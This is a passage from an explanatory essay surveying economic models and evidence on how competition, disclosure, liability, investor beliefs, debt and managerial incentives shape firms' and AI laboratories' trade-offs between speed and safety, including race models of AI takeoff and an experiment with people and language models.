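Choi and colleagues find that firms wait too long when their products are similar, testing is unreliable, the first-mover advantage is small and the risk is fairly high. With the values of *L*, *k* and δ used here, firms whose products share every fault can wait too long only if their tests catch fewer than about 95 per cent of faults. With better tests, the only mistake they can make is to rush. The risk must also be between about 11.4 and 13.5 per cent in this example. Above that range, waiting gives the firms the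 highest combined profit.

The pattern is similar when the firms' risks are only partly correlated. Choi and colleagues study the case in which *L* = 1, so that an accident costs no more than one period's profit, and assume that the firms settle on the more profitable outcome whenever two are possible. As λ rises above one half, the main problem is first a race, then excessive waiting. At λ = 0.6, for instance, a race is the main problem only if *k* exceeds 0.75. When λ is above about 0.73, the risk is so high that neither firm launches early, with or without competition.

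Firms may also wait when their products have nothing in common. If the first-mover advantage is small and each product will probably fail, a firm may hold back, hoping its rival will have an accident and leave it the whole market.

In practice, a company can only sometimes learn from a rival. If a rival's self-driving car crashed because its street map was outdated, Tesla would learn little, since it tries to do without such maps. Laboratories that train similar models in similar ways can learn more from each other's accidents. Releasing a product to find out whether it is safe also makes sense only if the company can withdraw it, and a laboratory that has published its model's weights can't take them back.

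If an accident would do far more damage than the firms pay for, the public may still be glad that they waited.

### Keeping bad news private

The firms in the last example do badly by waiting partly because neither sees the other's test results. An unsafe product has a 36 per cent chance of getting past at least one firm's tests. If the firms shared their results and both stopped whenever the product failed either firm's tests, the chance of an unsafe launch would be 4 per cent, assuming the tests' errors are independent. Their combined expected profit from waiting would rise from 0.448 to 0.832, above the 0.56 they could make by launching early.

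Sharing bad news may do much less good when only the first firm can win anything. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies firms that are considering the same project without knowing whether it is good. Each firm runs its own tests. If the project is bad, a firm's test will eventually fail, and the firm then drops out, with or without telling the others.

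Say the project has an even chance of being good, costs 0.8 and returns 1 if it is good. It is worth starting only if a firm is at least 80 per cent confident that it is good. Two firms compete, and each firm's tests would reveal a bad project at an average rate of once a year. If the firms publish every failure, eight months without a failure are enough to make them 80 per cent confident. Both then try to invest immediately, since a firm that waited would lose the project to the other, even though the expected profit at exactly 80 per cent confidence is zero.

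A single owner of both test programmes would wait much longer. If it discounted future income at 10 per cent a year, it would do best to invest after a little over two years, when its confidence that the project is good had reached about 99 per cent. The race raises the chance that a project that goes ahead is bad from about 1 per cent to 20 per cent.

When firms keep failures secret, a firm whose rival hasn't invested yet can't tell whether the rival's test has failed. The firm may come first only because a better-informed rival has given up, which Bobtcheff and colleagues call a winner's curse. They explain that firms respond by investing later, to gather more evidence of their own.

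Publishing failures removes this suspicion and lets everyone learn faster, but firms then use the time they save to invest sooner. Their expected profit is zero whether or not failures are published, so a project that goes ahead is just as likely to be bad. On these assumptions, a law requiring laboratories to publish failed safety tests could bring releases forward without making the released models any safer.

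If the firm that comes second also earns something, however, disclosure helps up to a point. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that regulators should weaken winner-take-all competition before promoting transparency. They also find that a firm known to disclose less has an advantage in the race, which would discourage any laboratory from being the first to open its records. Their model leaves out harm to outsiders, though. If people outside the firms could use published failures to protect themselves, disclosure would be more valuable than in the model.

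### Why the right liability doesn't stop the race

Making companies pay for accidents is the more familiar remedy. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a safe product also creates consumer surplus *C*, the value consumers get beyond the price they pay. If *D* is again the total harm from an accident, releasing an untested product for one period is worth (1 − λ) − λ*L* to the firm and (1 − λ)(1 + *C*) − λ*D* to society.

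If *L* = *D*/(1 + *C*), society's payoff is 1 + *C* times the firm's. Both payoffs have the same sign, so a firm with no rivals launches whenever society would want it to. For example, if *C* = 3 and *D* = 40, the right liability is 10. The firm pays a quarter of the damage because it receives a quarter of the benefit. If it had to pay all 40, it would hold back some products that would do more good than harm.

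The firms in the first worked example also faced a liability of 10. That was already the right amount for these values of *C* and *D*, but at *k* = 0.7 they still launched early. The total benefit to society is 3.78 if both wait and 3.38 if both launch early.

The rule fails because it aligns the firms' combined interest with society's, while the race comes from a conflict between each firm's own interest and their combined interest. The gain of 0.171 from preemption is money that one firm takes from the other. It cancels out when their profits are added, so it has no effect on a rule based on combined profit.

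A higher penalty could stop this race. At *k* = 0.7, both firms would certainly wait if liability were above about 12.4. But a court would need to know *k* to set that figure, and the same penalty would make a firm without rivals too cautious. A young company might also be unable to pay it.

Choi and colleagues also propose reducing the causes of the race. Governments could support open-weight models, which give customers an alternative to the leader's product and so lower *k*. They could give academic researchers more data and computing power, which might lead to more varied technologies and lower ρ. These measures may be too weak, especially when firms fear missing out, so Choi and colleagues think there may also be a case for regulating risky releases directly, as the EU's AI Act does.

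### Evidence from protein structures

Testing whether a race lowers quality requires many similar projects, an objective score for each, and a comparison group that isn't racing. AI releases offer none of these. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found all three in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Scientists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure's precision and its fit to the experimental data. The scientists can't manipulate these scores.

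Hill and Stein first estimated how important each of 20,434 structures would have looked before anyone solved it. They used facts such as the organism, the type of protein and the number of earlier papers to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

The important structures were over 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished them about two and a half months faster, on projects that typically took 1.8 years from data collection to deposit. The quality of these structures was also 0.7 standard deviations lower, a large difference relative to the typical spread of scores.

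Important proteins may be harder to solve, but that seems to explain only part of the quality gap. Allowing for the size and complexity of the structures reduced the gap by only a tenth, and much of it remained when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist. They also compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which have less reason to race because their public funding requires them to map many kinds of protein and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. If difficulty explained the whole gap, quality should fall with importance just as steeply in both, but it fell much more steeply in the ordinary laboratories. From this difference, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortened work on important structures by over four months and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

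They also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists, telling some that a rival team was probably working on the same project and others that it probably wasn't. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the rest, but planned only slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 per cent lower on an index of six precautions such as repeating key experiments. What people say they would do may differ from what they do, and only about a tenth of those invited completed the survey. Results from other sciences were broadly similar.

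One result fits less well. Structures in a recorded race were finished about five months sooner than others, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein explain this by arguing that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that recorded races measure this fear poorly. The survey supports them, since respondents put the chance of a rival at 57 per cent even for a less important project, whereas only about 8 per cent of the structures from ordinary laboratories had been in a recorded race. The true share is higher because the records miss rivals who gave up, but scientists may well be hurrying because of rivals who don't exist.

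The scientists were also hurrying for a fairly modest prize. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners. That gives the winner roughly 56 per cent of the two teams' combined citations, close to the lowest value of *k* in the worked example. Citations aren't profits, and a scientist who loses a race can also miss out on a place in a leading journal. Still, a small advantage seems to have been enough to lower the quality of the work.

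Other scientists later repaired most of the damage by solving the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, and that the best version of a structure appeared on average about four years after the first. A poor structure can delay the design of a drug, but scientists can always redo it, whereas a robotaxi company can't repair the harm from a fatal crash.

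The evidence also concerns scientists competing for credit, with no investors involved. It supports the claim that a prize for being first leads to hurried work, but it doesn't show whether investors can create the same pressure inside a company.

Structural biologists once had a custom for preventing races. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, usually the most uncertain part of the work, other teams left that protein alone, so the first team could take as long as it needed to finish. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarce, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret.

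## How the size of the prize divides effort between speed and safety

A laboratory can cut corners on safety without changing its release date by moving researchers, money or computing power from safety work to making its models more capable. Choi and colleagues study when firms release a finished technology. Other researchers have modelled how firms divide their effort during development, usually assuming the finished system could cause a catastrophe that reaches far beyond the firm that built it.

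### Rivals, hostility and information

This line of work began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford University technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability set by luck and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

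If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each of the other teams gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but as *e* rises it values a rival's success less, until at 1 that success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. A team that gives up a little safety is more likely to win, but its AI is more likely to cause a disaster if it does. With *n* teams, the two effects balance when each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower. For μ = 1, this gives:

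| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |

More rivals and more hostility between them both make a disaster more likely. A larger μ makes it less likely, because the winner then depends more on skill and less on skimping on safety.

Information can also increase the danger. Take two teams with *e* = 1 that know each other's capabilities, 0.7 and 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win with a level just under 0.3, and a 30 per cent chance of success is better than losing. The leader is secure only if its safety level is no higher than its lead, which is 0.2. The average lead between two such teams is a third, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds, compared with a half when neither team knows its own capability or the other's.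 *Racing to the precipice* calls this result surprising. Emery-Xu, however, finds in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that a race is safer when everyone knows everyone's capabilities than when each side knows only its own, unless a small advantage in performance almost guarantees victory.

In the model, "enmity" (*e*) measures only how much worse off a developer is if a rival wins than if it wins itself. Two companies that bear each other no ill will would still have an *e* close to 1 if the winner took nearly all the profit.

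### Racing for a prize with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model the race with a budget instead of luck. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

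When the number of firms passes a critical point, they keep racing even though the winner should expect a loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that safe AGI would earn the winner 100 and a catastrophe would cost every firm 300, whoever caused it. With few firms, the risk of catastrophe might be 15 per cent, and the winner would expect 85 − 45 = 40. With more firms, the risk might be 30 per cent, and the winner would expect 70 − 90 = −20. Every firm would then prefer that nobody built AGI, but each would still try to win because a firm that lost the race would expect −90.

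Quitting doesn't help much either. If five equal firms race at a risk of 30 per cent, each expects 14 − 90 = −76. A firm that quits gives up its chance of the prize but is still exposed to the catastrophe, so quitting is better only if it lowers the risk below about 25 per cent. An article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) suggests that this may explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while investing heavily in the technology. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that because the catastrophe hits every player equally, it cancels out of their decision about when to deploy, so making it worse doesn't slow them down.

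In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous when the number is above it.

Economists disagree about whether more rivals always mean more risk. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies players who compete through an unsafe activity that kills them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from adding a second competitor, and further competitors make the players less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the difference comes from the two models' assumptions. A regulator would need to know which model fits the AI industry before deciding whether to encourage mergers.

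### How much of the speed comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, models the race numerically. Three laboratories each start with an AI that can do the work of machine-learning engineers and develop it until it surpasses human experts in every field. Gan calls the time between these two points the takeoff period. Each laboratory uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower laboratory knows more about how to control its AI when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at one laboratory ruins all three.

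A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the danger enough. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added up over the whole takeoff period. Under a common rule that maximises the laboratories' combined profit, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers this total by 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of about 8.3 points, for three reasons:

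- It requires the same 0.25 points because it would rather have its profits sooner.
- It requires another 0.5 because it ignores the losses that a catastrophe would cause its two rivals.
- It requires another 7.5 because a month's delay gives those rivals a better chance of winning the commercial prize.

For *N* laboratories and a discount rate *r*, the full requirement is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where π is the prize's share of the industry's final value and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning it. Gan sets π at a half and κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

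Removing each reason for haste in turn gives these results:

| | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They ignore rivals' losses, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

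In Gan's model, racing raises the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 6 to 75 per cent. The contest's share of this increase depends on whether the laboratories already count all the hazard they add. If they don't, removing the contest lowers the chance from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the increase. If they do, removing it lowers the chance from 33 to 6 per cent, or 39 per cent of the increase. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. When Gan instead assumes that racing at full speed carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the average falls to 44 per cent, so the laboratories' disregard for each other's losses accounts for more of the increase than the contest does.

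The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the discount rate, the size of the prize and the share of computing power that racing laboratories use for capability research (half). The 69 months is calculated from the model, but it depends on how quickly safety research produces results, which Gan set using another judgement from the same scenario.

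Gan chose the value of κ to make the model's laboratories race at the assumed speed, rather than estimating it from data on customers or profits. The contest therefore accounts for whatever haste the other two reasons leave unexplained. If real laboratories hurry because of China or their founders' ambition, this method would count that haste as competition for the prize. The result shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain the assumed speed, but doesn't show that the contest causes it.

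The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, discounting and disregard for rivals' losses are enough to produce the assumed speed without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but those estimates don't assume such a rapid takeoff, so the comparable figure is probably higher.

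The common rule would nearly halt capability research. It looks attractive partly because the model leaves out the benefits to customers of better AI in the meantime. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by only 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be at least 47 per cent.

### The White House Accord

Gan also uses the model to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to on September 29, 2026. Each company promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, set up an internal team to check that these controls work, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The Accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast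 anyone develops AI.

In Gan's model, the Accord wouldn't slow the race, because each laboratory would gain as much from speed as before. The Accord could still reduce the danger if audits led to more safety work. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the laboratories would respond by racing faster. Combining the 25 per cent share with a common rule on speed would lower the chance to 4 per cent.

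The model probably exaggerates how freely a laboratory can speed up. Its laboratories earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so they lose no revenue when they take computing power away from customers. A real laboratory would lose revenue and might then struggle to raise money. The model also can't show whether the audits would work.

One laboratory's restraint achieves little without a rule for everyone. If a single laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a credible promise by one firm to slow down, since they expect its rivals to do the same. In Gan's model, rivals match a small slowdown with one of their own only if the prize is large compared with what each laboratory keeps regardless of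 who wins, and otherwise they speed up.

Gan finds that complete openness would slow the race as much as a common rule would. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and any laboratory's research would bring all of them closer to danger. In practice, laboratories would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could read what was published too.

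### When restraint can last

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one speed and keeps to it, so it can't punish a rival that speeds up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily in the background, and there is no danger until the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. After that, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed, or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

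In an invented example, racing adds 40 percentage points a year to a firm's own profit growth and takes 30 points off its rival's. Safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, firms discount the future at 15 per cent a year, and the risk of disaster is 10 per cent a year whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. If both firms slow to the speed of safety research, each is worth 10 times its current annual profit. If both race, each is worth 6.7 times. A firm that slows down while its rival races is worth only 2.9 times.

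A firm that expects its rival to race will therefore race as well. But if each firm holds back until the other races, and then races forever, racing first gives a firm a value of 6.7 instead of 10, so neither does it. Either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

The level of danger determines whether both outcomes are possible. In this example, if the risk is below 5 per cent a year, the extra growth from racing is worth more to both firms than the danger costs them, and restraint can't last. If the risk is above 20 per cent, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so permanent racing can't last either. Between these limits, the firms can get stuck in a race that both would prefer to avoid. In general, the limits are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the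 firms' top speed, α is the growth from a firm's own racing and β is the damage from its rival's. (This is exact when the risk stays constant once the leader is ahead of safety.)

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can see only the models its rival has released, the rival can race in private and build a lead before the firm responds. In the example, restraint lasts only if firms release their models within three years and four months of building them.

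Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour transparency about internal models, while Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing a rival's capability makes teams less careful. The conclusions differ because firms can use the information differently in each model. Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can use it only to work out how much safety they can give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to catch a rival that breaks away, which deters both firms from doing so.

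### People and language models in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 points more per round, whatever the other player chose. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 per cent chance of stopping after each round. When it stopped, the player who was further ahead won 100 points, worth £2.

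The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

The experiment didn't confirm either of its original predictions. The researchers expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but both groups chose Unsafe equally often, about 56 per cent of the time. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict how they raced either.

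The incentives may explain why the maximum risk had so little effect. A single Unsafe choice was enough to beat someone who always chose Safe. In a nine-round race, that choice carried a setback risk of only 10 per cent even in the group with a 90 per cent maximum risk, and it raised expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

The clearest pattern was imitation. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds of a participant choosing it in the next round were roughly 80 to 140 per cent higher, depending on the statistical model. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly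 more likely to choose it again. The researchers hadn't planned either analysis in advance.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on, tested seven language models in the same game. In races with two to five players, the models showed no common strategy. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to risk, to a rival's last move or to falling behind. Adding players didn't consistently make them more or less careful.

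The language models' choices are also harder to interpret than those of the human participants, who had to pass a comprehension test before they could play. Pham and colleagues found that a model could remember the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected earnings. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels for its answers, could change its later choices even though the game stayed the same. An Unsafe choice might therefore reflect confusion or wording as much as competitive pressure.

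Neither study can show whether a bigger prize makes players less careful, because the prize was 100 points in every race. Choosing Unsafe also earned players more in each round, so some might have chosen it even without a prize for winning.

### Where an investor's belief would enter

None of these models includes investors. Each treats a firm as a single decision-maker that knows the size of the prize and acts on it. One can still ask which number in the models would change if managers acted on investors' expectations of a winner-take-most market.

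In Armstrong and colleagues' model, investors' belief in a winner-take-most market would increase enmity (*e*), the gap between winning and losing. When two teams don't know their capabilities, increasing *e* from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%.

In Gan's model, a belief in winner-take-most markets would raise π, the prize's share of final value, or κ, the importance of a head start. These affect the speed of the race only through their product. Halving the product lowers the share of computing power used for capability research from 50 to 8 per cent, lengthens the takeoff period to 29 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49 per cent. Doubling it makes the laboratories stop serving customers and raises the chance of catastrophe to 81 per cent. Because the race in Gan's starting case is already fast, a belief in a smaller prize makes much more difference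 than a belief in a larger one.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint becomes more fragile if investors come to believe that progress mainly takes profit from rivals. In the example above, suppose that a firm's own racing adds 50 per cent a year to its profit instead of 40, and its rival's racing takes away 40 instead of 30. The firms are worth as much as before if both race or both pace themselves. But a race can last at risks of up to 25 per cent a year instead of 20, and restraint breaks down if firms keep their models private for more than two years and four months.

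Investors also decide how much money firms have and how many firms compete. If they back several rivals because they can't tell who will win, they may push the industry past the critical size beyond which, in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra money makes AGI more dangerous. If they concentrate their money on two or three laboratories, the same model suggests that some of it will pay for safety. Belief in a winner-take-most market could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how investors act on it.

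Overconfidence at one company may also affect the others. In Polborn's model, all the players choose the same level of unsafe activity even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player determines which levels can last. If one company's investors persuaded its managers that the prize was enormous, managers at other companies might take the same risks without sharing that belief.

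## How investors' beliefs reach a developer's decisions

Managers, rather than investors, usually set launch dates and testing budgets, so investors' belief that few firms will win affects safety only if it changes what managers gain or lose by waiting. What investors want managers to do depends on how much of an accident's cost the investors would bear.

### What shareholders can lose

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but creditors and people the company harms normally can't collect more from them. This can make a dangerous plan look better to shareholders than to everyone else.

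Suppose a company has two plans. The slow plan is worth $1.0 billion for certain. The fast plan is worth $1.2 billion with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 it ends in an accident that leaves the company worthless and does $5 billion of harm, for which nobody compensates the victims. Shareholders value the fast plan at 0.9 × 1.2 = $1.08 billion, so they prefer it. Subtracting the expected harm of 0.1 × 5 = $0.5 billion leaves the fast plan worth only $0.58 billion to society.

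Shareholders would choose differently if the company had to pay for even a fifth of the harm. If the law required it to insure against $1 billion of the harm, a fair premium would be $100 million, which would reduce the fast plan's value to shareholders to $0.98 billion.

But that remedy works only if the prize is modest. Suppose investors now believe that the market will have one winner, and that success with the fast plan is worth $2 billion instead of $1.2 billion. They would then value the plan at $1.8 billion. Even with insurance for the full $5 billion, at a premium of $0.5 billion, it would still be worth more to them than the slow plan. If the extra $0.8 billion is profit that a rival would otherwise have made, society gains nothing from it, and the fast plan is still worth $0.58 billion to society.

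### Venture funds and milestones

Venture funds have more reason than founders to favour risky plans, because they spread their money across many companies. Suppose a fund puts $100 million into each of ten start-ups. Each start-up can follow a cautious plan, which will certainly make the fund's stake worth $200 million, or a bold plan, which has a 10 per cent chance of making it worth $3 billion and otherwise leaves it worthless. The bold plan makes the stake worth $300 million on average. If all ten start-ups choose it and their fortunes are independent, the fund has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, which would at least triple its money. A founder with only one company would have a 90 per cent chance of getting nothing, and might well prefer the cautious plan.

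The fund's preference comes from its belief about the market. If it expected the market to support ten profitable firms, its stake might be worth only $500 million if the bold plan succeeded. The plan would then be worth $50 million on average, and the fund would prefer caution too.

A commercially risky plan needn't be unsafe, though. A start-up can bet on an unproven model design and still test the result thoroughly. Venture funding encourages companies to risk commercial failure, but this leads them to cut safety corners only when testing could keep them from winning the market.

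Funding deadlines make developers more likely to cut testing short. Investors often release money in stages, each conditional on the company reaching an agreed milestone. SoftBank, for example, made part of its investment in Cruise depend on readiness for commercial service. Suppose another month of testing would cut a robotaxi company's chance of a serious crash by 2 percentage points, and a crash would cost the company $1 billion. The month would save an expected $20 million and cost $10 million in lost fares, so the company would keep testing. Now suppose the company will be worth $2 billion if it launches by 31 December and collects its next payment, and nothing if it misses the date. If the extra month raises the chance of missing the date by 5 percentage points, the delay costs another $100 million in expected value, so the company launches.

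The condition for releasing the money matters more than paying it in stages. An investor who released it after a million miles without a serious crash would give the company a financial reason to be careful. The company's other funding options matter too. If it could replace the missed payment by raising money elsewhere on terms that cost it $100 million, the month's delay would add only $5 million to its costs, and it would keep testing.

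### Debt and computing commitments

Debt makes the gamble in the first example more attractive. If the company owes $0.5 billion, the slow plan leaves shareholders with $0.5 billion. The fast plan leaves them with $0.7 billion if it works, or $0.63 billion on average. Their average gain from the fast plan is now 26 per cent, compared with 8 per cent without debt, because lenders bear part of the loss if the plan fails. Lenders can anticipate this and charge more interest or write conditions into the loan.

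AI companies increasingly have debts of this kind, or long contracts that resemble them. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, reported in *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026) that the industry would have to fund more of its investment by borrowing and less from cash flow. According to its *Annual Economic Report 2026*, the five largest data-centre operators were set to spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026, more than their earnings could comfortably cover. Laboratories have also promised to buy chips or computing power for years ahead, often from their own shareholders.

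A fixed bill gives a laboratory a reason to launch early if it might run out of money before the revenue arrives. The laboratory is then in a similar position to the robotaxi company with a December deadline. If it has plenty of cash, the bill shouldn't affect its decision, because a laboratory that owes $1 billion a month for computing power owes it whether its new model is on sale or still in testing.

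Chips also lose value while a company waits. CITP Blog's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years, because heavy use wears them out and newer chips are much faster. The figure is uncertain, since it rests partly on the opinion of one unnamed Google engineer. With a three-year life, $36 billion of chips would lose about $1 billion of value a month, twice as much as with a six-year life. A laboratory that waits can still use the chips for research or more testing, so it doesn't waste all of that value. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) point out in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* that new companies could buy long-lived equipment cheaply after the telecoms crash of 2001, but that AI chips wear out too fast to give newcomers the same opportunity after an AI crash. The survivors might therefore keep more of the market, which would make surviving more valuable.

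The belief that only a few companies will dominate may itself be a cause of the borrowing. The BIS suggests in its annual report that this belief may partly drive the investment race. *The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper from July 2026, models AI as a winner-take-most contest, using figures from company accounts and published deals. It estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, rising to about three times if demand responds less to price.

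A simplified, hypothetical example shows how this happens. Two companies split an industry's revenue in proportion to what each invests. Total revenue is $200 billion if they invest $100 billion between them, and $300 billion if they invest $225 billion. A single owner would invest $100 billion and make a profit of $100 billion. The competing companies invest $225 billion and make only $75 billion between them, because each counts the revenue it takes from the other as a gain. The less revenue new capacity adds to the industry, the more of each company's investment goes into taking revenue from its rival.

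In *The AI investment race*, debt worsens the consequences of overinvestment but doesn't cause it. AI hardware has few other uses, so companies that must sell it in a downturn get poor prices, and their losses grow with the amount they owe. Committing money early to gain a head start makes a bust more likely. One company's failure can also spread to others that hold its shares or depend on its orders.

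The estimate measures investment, not danger, because a laboratory that buys 50 per cent too many chips could use some of them for safety research. The paper supports the claim that a winner-take-most contest leads to heavy spending, and so to companies that need revenue quickly. It does not establish whether those companies neglect safety.

### Why managers inflate today's results

Jeremy Stein (1989) showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* that share prices can lead managers to sacrifice next year's profit to improve this year's, even when investors see through it. Economists had once doubted this, arguing that if investors are rational, such a sacrifice will only lower the share price.

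In his model, investors use a company's current earnings to predict its future ones, but can't tell how much of those earnings comes from neglecting something that will matter later. Suppose every company inflates its earnings by $10 million in this way. A company with true earnings of $100 million reports $110 million, investors subtract the usual $10 million, and the share price is right. An honest manager who reported $100 million would look like the manager of a $90 million company. So every manager keeps inflating earnings, even though investors aren't fooled and all the companies are worse off.

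The strength of the temptation depends on how much the manager cares about today's share price. If investors give current earnings a weight *w* in predicting future earnings, and the normal rate of return is *r*, an extra dollar of earnings this year raises the company's market value by *w*/*r*. That is $2 if *w* is 0.2 and *r* is 10 per cent. For each extra dollar earned on their shares, a manager who sells a tenth of them now gains the dollar, paid as a dividend, and 20 cents from the higher price. The manager bears only nine tenths of next year's loss on those shares, because the new shareholders bear the rest. With that loss discounted at 10 per cent, raising earnings by a dollar is worthwhile for the manager unless it costs the company more than $1.47 next year.

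In other words, the manager will turn down any hidden investment that returns less than 47 per cent, though shareholders would want everything above 10 per cent. The general formula for the lowest acceptable return is (1 + *r*)/(1 − *s*) × (1 + *sw*/*r*) − 1. With *r* at 10 per cent, it gives:

| Fraction of shares sold now | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.2 | *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
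| One tenth | 22% | 47% | 83% |
| One fifth | 38% | 93% | 175% |

Managers can care about today's share price even if they don't plan to sell their shares. Stein notes that *s* can also stand for the chance of a takeover, which would force them to sell, or for the company's need to issue new shares. Pay that depends on the share price has the same effect.

Safety work fits Stein's model well because outsiders can't see most of it. A laboratory's accounts include the salaries of the people who try to make an AI model misbehave before its release, but don't show whether they had two weeks or two months. If these testers find nothing, investors can't tell whether the AI model was safe or the search was poor. Investors can easily see a new data centre, though, and Stein expects managers to protect visible spending. A laboratory under pressure might therefore shorten its testing while it builds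 more data centres.

Safety is more tempting to neglect than Stein's examples. In his model, neglect this year certainly hurts the company next year. By contrast, a laboratory that skips a test usually suffers no harm, and if an accident does happen, it may come years later, under another manager, and mostly hurt people outside the company.

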